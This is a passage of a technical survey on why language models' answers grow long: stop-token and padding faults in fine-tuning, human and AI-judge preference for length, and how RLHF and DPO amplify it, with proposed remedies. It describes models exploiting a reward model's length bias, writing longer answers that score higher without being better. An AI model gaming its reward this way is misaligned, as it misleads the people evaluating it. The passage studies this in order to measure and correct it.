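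Llama 3's developers excluded the end-of-turn tokens from the loss in the DPO stage. When they left these tokens in, the model sometimes repeated the end of its text or stopped abruptly. They suspect this happened because both answers in a pair contain the same token, so the loss pushed the model to make that token more likely in the preferred answer and less likely in the rejected one.

The training data and the software also have to use the same end token. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a code-writing system, warns that Qwen's base and chat models use different end tokens. Mixing them produced replies that never ended or broke off in the middle of a function. The developers fixed this by ending every example with the same token. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of the documentation for the widely used fine-tuning library TRL, gives similar advice for Qwen2.5. If a model writes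 its end-of-turn token but the software stops only at the document separator, generation continues past the end of the reply.

### When long replies lose their end-of-turn token

Fine-tuning software often limits the length of an example to save memory. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* says that TRL cuts long examples by default and warns that important tokens at the end may be lost. Suppose the limit is 1,024 tokens and an example has a 200-token prompt and a 1,000-token reply. The model trains on the first 824 tokens of the reply but not on its end-of-turn token.

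The documentation doesn't cover how this affects stopping, but the effects follow from the loss. If most replies fit within the limit, the model still learns to end short replies and has trouble only with long ones. If every reply is too long, the data contains no end-of-turn tokens. Long prompts can cause the same problem even when the reply is short. Llama 3's long-context examples averaged about 37,400 tokens of prompt and conversation before the final reply, so a limit of 8,192 tokens would typically remove the whole reply.

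Packing doesn't necessarily preserve the end-of-turn token. TRL's default method, a form of best-fit packing, discards the part of an example beyond the length limit. A second option splits long examples and keeps all the pieces, so the end-of-turn token survives, though possibly in a piece without the prompt. *CodeForge-MA* instead cuts from the left, which removes the beginning of the prompt but keeps the reply and its ending.

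### When padding hides the stop token

Without packing, the examples in a batch have different lengths. The software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens and leaves those tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce them. Some models have no padding token, and a common shortcut is to pad with the stop token.

Using the stop token as padding goes wrong if the software finds padding by looking for that token. It then excludes every copy from the loss, including the real one at the end of the reply. This removes the term $-\log p(\text{stop} \mid y)$ and leaves only the terms for places where the reply continued. Each of those terms gets smaller as the model gives less probability to stopping, so the loss is lowest when the stop probability is zero everywhere. Unlike a length limit, this affects short replies too.

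Huang and colleagues advise against the shortcut for this reason. They note that a model trained this way would often keep writing its summary without stopping. Their final model, trained with a separate padding token, learned to end its summaries. They add that the fault could worsen RLHF's tendency to lengthen outputs. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) gives the same warning and uses the unknown-word token as padding in two models that had no padding token.

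Hugging Face's *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, an older page of the TRL documentation, also tells users to keep the padding and stop tokens different. Yet according to the current documentation, TRL uses the stop token as padding if the user hasn't set another. This causes the fault if the software excludes every position that contains the token, but not if it records which positions it filled and excludes only those.

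Changing the decoding settings can't repair either fault properly. An output cap cuts the text off but doesn't teach the model where to end its reply. Developers can catch both faults before training by checking that the last target counted in the loss for each example is the end-of-turn token.

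## Do people prefer longer answers, and by how much?

People usually prefer the longer of two answers. In one large set of human judgments, answers at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative won 73% of the time. The effect looks smaller after researchers control for differences between the models that wrote the answers, and in at least one dataset it is barely detectable. Some of the preference is reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more information. AI judges, which now replace people in many comparisons, usually favour longer answers more than people do.

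### How people compare two answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, shows visitors two answers to the same prompt without naming the models, and visitors vote for the better one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison inside an ordinary chat application. Users occasionally see two answers in mid-conversation and choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad". Other researchers pay specialists. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 annotators compare answers in seven languages and give written reasons on five criteria, which took about 12 minutes per pair.

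A vote shows which answer won, but not why. A voter may pick the longer answer because it corrects a mistake, gives a useful example, or looks thorough. Voters' explanations are not always reliable. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a similar site run by the French Ministry of Culture. When a prompt came up again, the site decided at random whether to stream a new answer as the model wrote it or to show a stored answer all at once. Across 265 texts, the same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect, although the words were identical.

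### Separating length from quality

Longer answers could win more often simply because better models write them. To allow for this, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength $\beta$ and predicts the winner from the difference in strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for length:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma d), \qquad d = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

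Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Dividing the length difference by the total length makes it relative, so a 20-token gap is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

The regression can separate the effect of length from model strength because the same two models answer many of the same prompts, and the difference in length between their answers varies. The fit raises the length coefficient $\gamma$ if model A beats model B mainly when A's answer is longer, and raises A's strength $\beta_A$ if A wins just as often when its answer is shorter.

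The coefficient $\gamma$ is the change in the log-odds of winning when $d$ rises by one unit and the two models stay the same. If $\gamma$ were zero, length would make no difference to the vote between those two models. To compare length with other features of style, the Arena's researchers rescale each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation.

A positive length coefficient doesn't prove that voters reward length itself. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. That improvement raises the length coefficient because $\beta$ measures only a model's average strength, not the quality of a particular answer.

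### How large the preference is

LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena at the time, first published this analysis in August 2024. It covered headers, bold text and lists as well as length. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

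A 2025 follow-up, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emojis and emotional tone to the regression and found a length coefficient of 0.2381. A one-standard-deviation advantage in length therefore multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.27, which raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 56% when two models are equally strong.

Raw win rates show a larger gap. In Scale AI's comparisons, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If the remaining 13% were ties, the longer answer won about 77% of the decided votes. Some of that advantage comes from the models rather than from length. But when Scale AI controlled for length alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, so length had contributed to their high ranks.

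Long answers also take longer to arrive, but the wait is unlikely to explain why people prefer them. Scale AI found that users tended to prefer answers with longer loading times, and suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of careful thought. In the French data, however, Chen and colleagues found no detectable change in an answer's chance of winning when busy servers slowed it down. They could rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for a doubling of the wait.

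*Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) looked at 14 datasets that developers commonly use for training and found that the preferred answers were generally longer. The 73% figure comes from *BA-DPO* (2026), which analysed 30,847 human judgments from the MultiPref dataset, leaving out ties. In 58.7% of them, one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer answer won in 73% of those pairs, which is 0.99 in log-odds. That number isn't comparable with the Arena's 0.2381, because it covers only pairs with a large length gap and doesn't control for which models wrote the answers.

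In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found a much weaker pattern in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset with about 169,000 pairs. The preferred answer was only 2.87 words longer on average. But most pairs were close in length, so we can infer little from this average about which answer people choose when one is much longer.

The preference for longer answers also depends on the task. Paper Notes' *Search Arena*, a summary of a study of chatbots that search the web, gives a length coefficient of 0.334 overall and 0.156 for factual questions, so the advantage of longer answers was less than half as large on factual questions. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites research in which people found shorter replies to most queries about as helpful and at least as efficient, but a bare confirmation felt least helpful when people set timers and reminders. The paper also predicts,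 but does not measure, that people who enjoy demanding thought will prefer detailed replies.

### An experiment that reversed the lengths

In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the role of length more directly by changing it. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement. They told it to aim for an excellent, good or intermediate standard on six qualities, which included precision and completeness but not length. Practising lawyers then made 1,530 choices between answers of different standards, with no ties allowed.

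The lawyers picked the answer written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so the result could reflect a preference for quality, length, or both. The size of the difference in length had little effect. The lawyers chose the higher-standard answer in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest differences and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, where the answers differed by more than 960 words.

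In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The researchers kept each excellent answer and had Claude rewrite the weaker one, still aiming for the lower standard. Claude had to make it longer than the excellent answer by as many words as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new target was 1,800.

The excellent answers won 70.3% of these comparisons before the reversal but only 43.7% after it, so the lawyers then chose the weaker answer more often than not. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 11.3 to 41.1 percentage points.

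Yang, Chen and colleagues used a simple model to split the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a remainder $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$. About 66% of the excellent answers' original lead was therefore associated with length, though the confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%. If both answers were the same length, the model predicts that the excellent one would win 57% of the time.

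The calculation assumes that reversing the lengths left every other difference between the answers unchanged. If Claude used the extra words for useful analysis, the weaker answer improved, and $L$ partly measures quality. If Claude added padding, the weaker answer got worse and still won more often, so $L$ is too low. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases, but it does show that lawyers' choices between answers to the same task can change when the lengths do, which a regression on existing votes couldn't establish.

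### Information or a shortcut?

Length bias is a preference for longer answers that isn't explained by their quality. If people prefer a longer answer because it covers an exception that the shorter one leaves out, that isn't length bias.

Hu and colleagues divide the quality of an answer into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which tends to grow with length. They tested this by changing GPT-4's answers and having GPT-4 compare them with the originals. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer repeated three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons against a single copy. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost to ordinary answers of similar length.

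The judge therefore responded to more than word count. But it was an AI model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people. Hu and colleagues' measure of information is also questionable. They use conditional entropy, which is higher when a text is harder to predict, so an irrelevant but surprising paragraph would raise it. In their data, it also rose with the word count.

The speed at which lawyers compared answers suggests that people use length as a shortcut. The median comparison in the original legal study took 1.92 minutes, although half of the pairs differed by about 600 words or more, so the lawyers probably did not read every answer closely. Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they used rules of thumb, such as favouring the longer text.

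In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 votes from clinicians comparing AI answers to medical questions. The winning answers tended to be longer, yet clinicians failed 49.6% of long answers on accuracy, compared with 24.1% of short ones. The extra length may not have caused the errors, because some models worked on much harder cases, such as reading heart traces.

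In a smaller set of 5,168 comparisons, clinicians chose the answer they had rated as less accurate in only 2.1% of cases. In about another 37%, they had rated the two answers equally accurate, so other features could determine their choice. Elhassan and colleagues found that length, clarity and completeness, which they call "surface" features, together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But completeness is part of a good medical answer, so this result doesn't show how much of the preference is bias.

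### How AI judges compare with people

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers because this is cheaper than paying people, but the models can be more or less sensitive to length than people are. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 AI judges on 2,205 pairs of answers that people had also judged, and ten of them chose the longer answer more often than the people did. The size of the difference varied with the language and the criterion.

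In a test of long-form answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found 419 cases in which OpenAI's GPT-4o chose a different answer than people did. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o picked a long answer over a concise one that people preferred.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to clinicians' questions. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, though better models may also have written longer answers. An experiment they cite by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues provides stronger evidence of bias. Long medical answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Extra information can't explain those scores, because it was irrelevant to the questions.

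Some AI judges show little of this bias. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared AI and human scores for answers about computer code, and length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between them. Judges differed widely in the legal study. On its original pairs, where the better answer was nearly always the longer one, lawyers chose that answer 66.9% of the time, GPT-5.4 59.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 89.0%. Claude may have been better at recognising quality or more biased toward length, and we can't tell which from these pairs.

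Pairs of answers where the better one is known can separate a preference for length from the ability to recognise quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when it is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a bias of 20 percentage points towards length. A judge that recognises quality well would be accurate in both cases.

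### Comparing answers at equal length

An AI judge's preference for longer answers can badly distort a ranking. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran the baseline model against itself but asked for different amounts of detail. It had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

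Their correction predicts the judge's choice between model $m$ and baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,c_x\right)$$

The first term is the difference in overall strength between the two models. The second is the effect of length, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. Because tanh levels off, very large gaps in length have little more effect than moderate ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $c_x$, which may affect the two models differently. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rates over all instructions. This estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

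With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline model scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena's human votes still reflected people's own preference for length, so the better match suggests that the uncorrected test had exaggerated that preference, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.07$).

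Setting the length term to zero removes any benefit that the regression attributes to length, including the benefit of useful information in longer answers. It also relies on a prediction, since the judge never sees the answers at equal length. In AdapAlpaca, a test by Hu and colleagues, the judge instead compares the model's answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. This test still can't penalise a model for writing too much, because a model that took 800 words to answer a yes-or-no question would be compared with a baseline answer of about 800 words.

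## How does training on preferences make answers longer?

Preference training can turn a slight preference for longer answers in the labels into a large increase in length. Training favours the answers with the highest score, and each added token can raise the score a little. In an early study, the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the labelled pairs, but the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

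### From a small preference to a large shift

In RLHF, developers first train the reward model $r$ on the labelled pairs by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a reward for each answer in place of a strength for each language model. If one kind of answer beats another 57% of the time, the loss is lowest when the difference in reward gives a probability of 0.57.

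Developers then adjust the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage and the KL weight $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, use a known solution to this problem. Without the length term that they add, it is

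$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

If the longer answer wins 57% of pairs that differ by 100 tokens, the difference in reward is $\log(0.57/0.43) \approx 0.28$, or about 0.0028 per token. With a KL weight of 0.1, the formula divides this difference by 0.1 before taking the exponential. Odds of 1.3 to 1 in the labels thus lead training to multiply the longer answer's probability, relative to the shorter one's, by about 17.

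To find the effect on average length, assume that the original lengths $\ell$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and that each token adds $c$ to the reward. Multiplying the two factors gives

$$e^{-(\ell-\mu)^2/2s^2}\; e^{c\ell/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(\ell-\mu-cs^2/\beta)^2/2s^2}$$

This is another normal distribution with the same spread, moved up by $cs^2/\beta$. For a standard deviation of 60 tokens, the shift is $0.0028 \times 3{,}600 / 0.1$, or about 100 tokens. If a model's answers averaged 200 tokens before, they would now average 300, which is longer than about 95% of its earlier answers. Yet the reward model would predict that the new answers beat the old ones only about 57% of the time.

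The calculation also assumes that the rest of an answer's quality is independent of its length, so training can improve quality without changing the length shift. If better answers tend to be longer, length increases by more than the calculation predicts, and by less if they tend to be shorter. It also assumes that the reward keeps rising at the same rate beyond the lengths in the labelled data, and that training reaches the optimum.

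An optimum exists here because the normal distribution makes very long answers extremely rare. With a constant stop probability of 0.005, each additional token would multiply an answer's weight by $0.995 \times e^{0.028}$, or about 1.02, so the weights would grow without limit and no optimum would exist. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (Malladi, 2024) makes the general point that $Z$ may not exist unless something bounds the length or the reward falls as answers grow.

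### How much of the improvement was length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured the effect by training Llama models of 7 billion parameters with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was then the usual reinforcement learning method for RLHF. They used three sets of preference data. WebGPT has human judgments of answers to general questions. Stack has pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, labelled by upvotes. RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote the preferred and rejected replies under different instructions, such as to be unhelpful.

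Average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The output cap was about 256 tokens, so Stack answers could not get much longer.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Gains within a group can't come from answers moving into longer groups. These gains made up 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 53% on Stack and 27% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, the share was still only 15%.

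They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. It preferred the answers of the models trained on length alone in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, and those of the models trained with ordinary RLHF in 58%, 58% and 63%.

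The judges' preference for length could explain part of this, but probably not all. When Singhal and colleagues instead sampled eight answers from the original model and kept the longest, the win rates were 48%, 57% and 52%. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from the length-trained model, yet they won less often. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also lowered the win rate on those two datasets, to 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

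### Why the reward model relied on length

Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 55.7% of the WebGPT labels, 59.6% of the Stack labels and 63.1% of the RLCD labels. But the reward models depended on length more than one would expect from these figures. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72.

Singhal and colleagues traced this to the way the reward models learned. They recorded the gap between the two rewards in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, the model had usually given the longer answer the higher reward, even if the shorter one was labeled as better. A small set of easy pairs seems to have taught the reward model to use length, because it could learn little else from the data.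 The preference for longer answers can therefore grow in the reward model and then again in the language model.

When a reward model was trained to recognise harmless answers, its rewards had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Singhal and colleagues point out that a short refusal is often harmless. Training on these rewards with PPO didn't lengthen the answers, so whether PPO lengthens answers depends on the reward.

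### Seven attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to the reinforcement learning and three to the reward model's training. The table shows the average length in tokens, followed by the win rate against ordinary RLHF. A dash means there was no usable result, usually because the reward didn't rise during training.

| Version | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
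| Ordinary RLHF | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL weight tripled | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long answers left out of updates | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Length penalty added to reward | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Rewards rescaled | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Reward data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added to reward data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
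| Reward data limited to low-confidence pairs | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

None of the four changes to the reinforcement learning kept answers at their original length, and all of them gave a lower reward than ordinary RLHF. According to the formula above, tripling the KL weight should cut the increase in length to a third. On WebGPT the increase fell much further, from 130 tokens to 20, while on RLCD it didn't fall at all. The formula describes a fully trained model, but these runs stopped after 150 to 200 steps.

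Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data by removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length gap. This worked best on Stack, where the trained model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF and beat the ordinary version. It failed on WebGPT, where the reward model trained on the balanced data picked the right answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the labels no longer favoured longer answers overall.

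Adding mismatched answers meant pairing a real answer to a prompt with a random answer to another prompt, and labelling the real one as better. On WebGPT, this roughly halved the correlation between reward and length without making the reward model less accurate, but answers still got longer.

The models were small, and the win rates came from AI judges. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, so a modest increase in size wouldn't have solved the problem.

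### What later studies found

Later reward models still gave higher scores to detailed answers. Hu and colleagues used ten widely used reward models to score concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4. The average score was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones, and all ten models ranked the three kinds in that order. The detailed answers also contained more information, so the higher scores aren't necessarily a mistake.

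RLHF still makes newer language models' answers longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward model, using prompts from Chatbot Arena. The model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

A reward that favours short answers makes responses shorter. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training with scores from a fixed model, which tended to score short attempts higher. With the raw scores as the reward, responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points. In another experiment, the researchers varied how strongly they corrected the scores for length. Responses became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with full correction. The scores estimated correctness, not human preference, but the experiment shows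 that response length follows whatever length trend remains in the reward.

### Why DPO lengthens answers too

DPO's formula comes from the same objective as RLHF. Its loss is the reward model's loss above, with this quantity as the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term compares the probability of a token with its probability before training. At the start, all the terms are zero, so length has no effect on the reward. Once training changes the probabilities, a longer answer has more nonzero terms to add up. If every token becomes 1% more probable and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 100-token answer has a reward of about 0.1 and a 300-token answer about 0.3.

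In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is longer, and that such pairs dominate training. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because DPO gives a pair less weight as the gap between its rewards grows. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) also reports a larger loss for pairs whose preferred answer was longer, which is hard to reconcile with an overestimated reward.

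*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation, that a long answer has a very low total probability, which makes the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability large. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and the derivative of the probability with respect to them is proportional to the probability, so the two effects cancel by the chain rule. The paper's experiments are more persuasive. Giving less weight to the tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer made the trained models' answers 10% to 40% shorter than with standard DPO.

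The effect on the stop token is easier to see in the update for one pair, which moves the parameters in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l)$$

Imagine a single parameter $b$ that is added to the stop token's score at every position. Raising $b$ helps an answer's log probability once, at its end, and hurts it at every position in proportion to the stop probability $h_t$ there. The derivative is $1 - \sum_t h_t$. For the pair, the 1s cancel and the update changes $b$ in proportion to

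$$\sum_{t \le |y_l|} h_t \;-\; \sum_{t \le |y_w|} h_t$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length and each sum uses that answer's own stop probabilities. With a stop probability of 0.005 throughout, a preferred answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 give $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$. The update lowers the stop token's score, so the model writes more. Swapping the labels gives +1. If longer answers win more often, the decreases outweigh the increases. Leaving the end-of-turn tokens out of the loss, as Llama 3's developers did, would barely change this result because their contributions cancel anyway. A review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), likewise concludes that DPO's update encourages longer answers when the preferred ones are systematically longer.

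Answers can become much longer even when the preferred answers in the data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Park and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogue data, where preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers became almost twice as long as the original model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ led to longer answers, as the RLHF formula predicts. Singhal and colleagues also found that DPO lengthened answers on the same three tasks as before, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD.

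Park and colleagues found that DPO's reward had little or no correlation with length on the labelled answers. On answers written by the trained models, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward. The length bias therefore appeared mainly outside the training data, a pattern that the example with a constant reward per token doesn't capture. Developers can miss the bias if they check the reward only on labelled pairs.

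### Dividing by length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's sum with an average. SimPO's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. SimPO doesn't use the original model for comparison, which makes the division essential. If every token has a log probability of −1, a 300-token answer totals −300 and a 100-token answer −100. To prefer the longer one without dividing, the model would have to make its tokens far more probable. With averages, both answers start at −1.

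Meng and colleagues tested SimPO without dividing by length. The model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. The correlation between an answer's length and its average log probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which was close to the value before preference training. DPO's comparison with the original model therefore seems to reduce the problem, but less than dividing by length does.

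Malladi derives a similar loss from an assumption about AI judges. Suppose the judge's reward is an answer's length multiplied by an underlying quality $r^*$:

$$r_{\text{judge}}(y) = |y|\, r^*(y)$$

Training for $r^*$ instead of the judge's full reward means setting $r^*(y) = \log \pi(y)/|y|$ and substituting it into the usual comparison of two rewards. This gives SimPO's loss without the margin and with $\beta$ equal to 1. Malladi says the derivation worked backwards from the idea of dividing by length, and that nothing guarantees $r^*$ follows the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation also needs a stronger assumption than the RLHF example, where each token added the same amount to the reward. Here, a token must add more to the reward of a good answer than to that of a poor one.

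Dividing by length doesn't guarantee short answers. It made SimPO's answers up to 25% shorter in most cases, but in some settings they were still up to 26% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval. The stop-token calculation suggests one reason is that the model can still learn from the labels that longer answers win, even though SimPO reduces the influence of long answers on training. With the same constant stop probability, the effect of the pair on $b$ is now proportional to $1/300 - 1/100$, which is still negative.

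### Are the longer answers simply better?

Longer answers are sometimes better. One WebGPT question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet could separate. Before RLHF, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options at length. But a short answer could have been just as correct, so the improvement may not have needed the extra text.

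Comparing answers of similar length helps to separate gains in quality from the effect of length. Hu and colleagues tested Tulu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Average length rose by about 80 words at each of three model sizes. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the small, medium and large models, compared with 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, their length-matched test. DPO therefore did more than make answers longer, although the added length made the gains look larger.

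Li, Lou and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-8B with a reward that decreased as answers got longer. This version's answers averaged 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard-Auto, almost the same as before training, and its score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The ordinary RLHF version scored 90.6 with answers twice as long. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary RLHF raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 40.1% to 33.9%. The version with the modified reward improved on both tests.

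These results show that much of the added length was unnecessary, but they don't justify treating all length as bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites research in which attempts to remove the effect of length on the reward often overcorrected and made models perform worse. It proposes the narrower goal that a reward model shouldn't score a wrong answer higher merely because it is longer.

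## Can the preference for length be removed from the reward?

Developers can remove most of the link between length and reward, but preference labels don't show how much of it to remove. In the MultiPref data, the longer answer won 73% of the pairs with a large gap in length. Longer answers may usually have been better, the annotators may have liked length for its own sake, or both. Most remedies are based on the assumption that length deserves no reward. Some go further and leave the model with a preference for short answers.

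### Changing the preference data

The simplest remedy is to balance the data by length, but this worked on only one of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues tried. Balancing also removes the surplus wins by long answers, even when those answers were better. If long answers win 60% of the time because they are better, balancing discards a third of those correct judgments.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) that measured the effects of balancing. Balancing made the reward depend less on length, but it lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Giving the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, a method described below, had the same effects. These failures are disagreements with the annotators, so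 they are harmful only if the annotators were right to prefer the longer answer, as they probably were for requests such as a step-by-step proof.

Causal methods aim for a reward that stays the same when only the length of an answer changes:

$$r(x, y) = r(x, y')$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y'$ is a version of answer $y$ with the same content but a different length. Developers could add a penalty to the loss for the difference between the two scores, but they would need pairs of answers that differ only in length. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead adds training pairs in which one answer belongs to a different prompt, and labels the answer that fits the prompt as better. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram. The added pairs also mainly train the reward model to recognise relevance, and it can't learn from them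 whether another paragraph improves a relevant answer.

### Separating length from quality in the reward model

ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x,y) + r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

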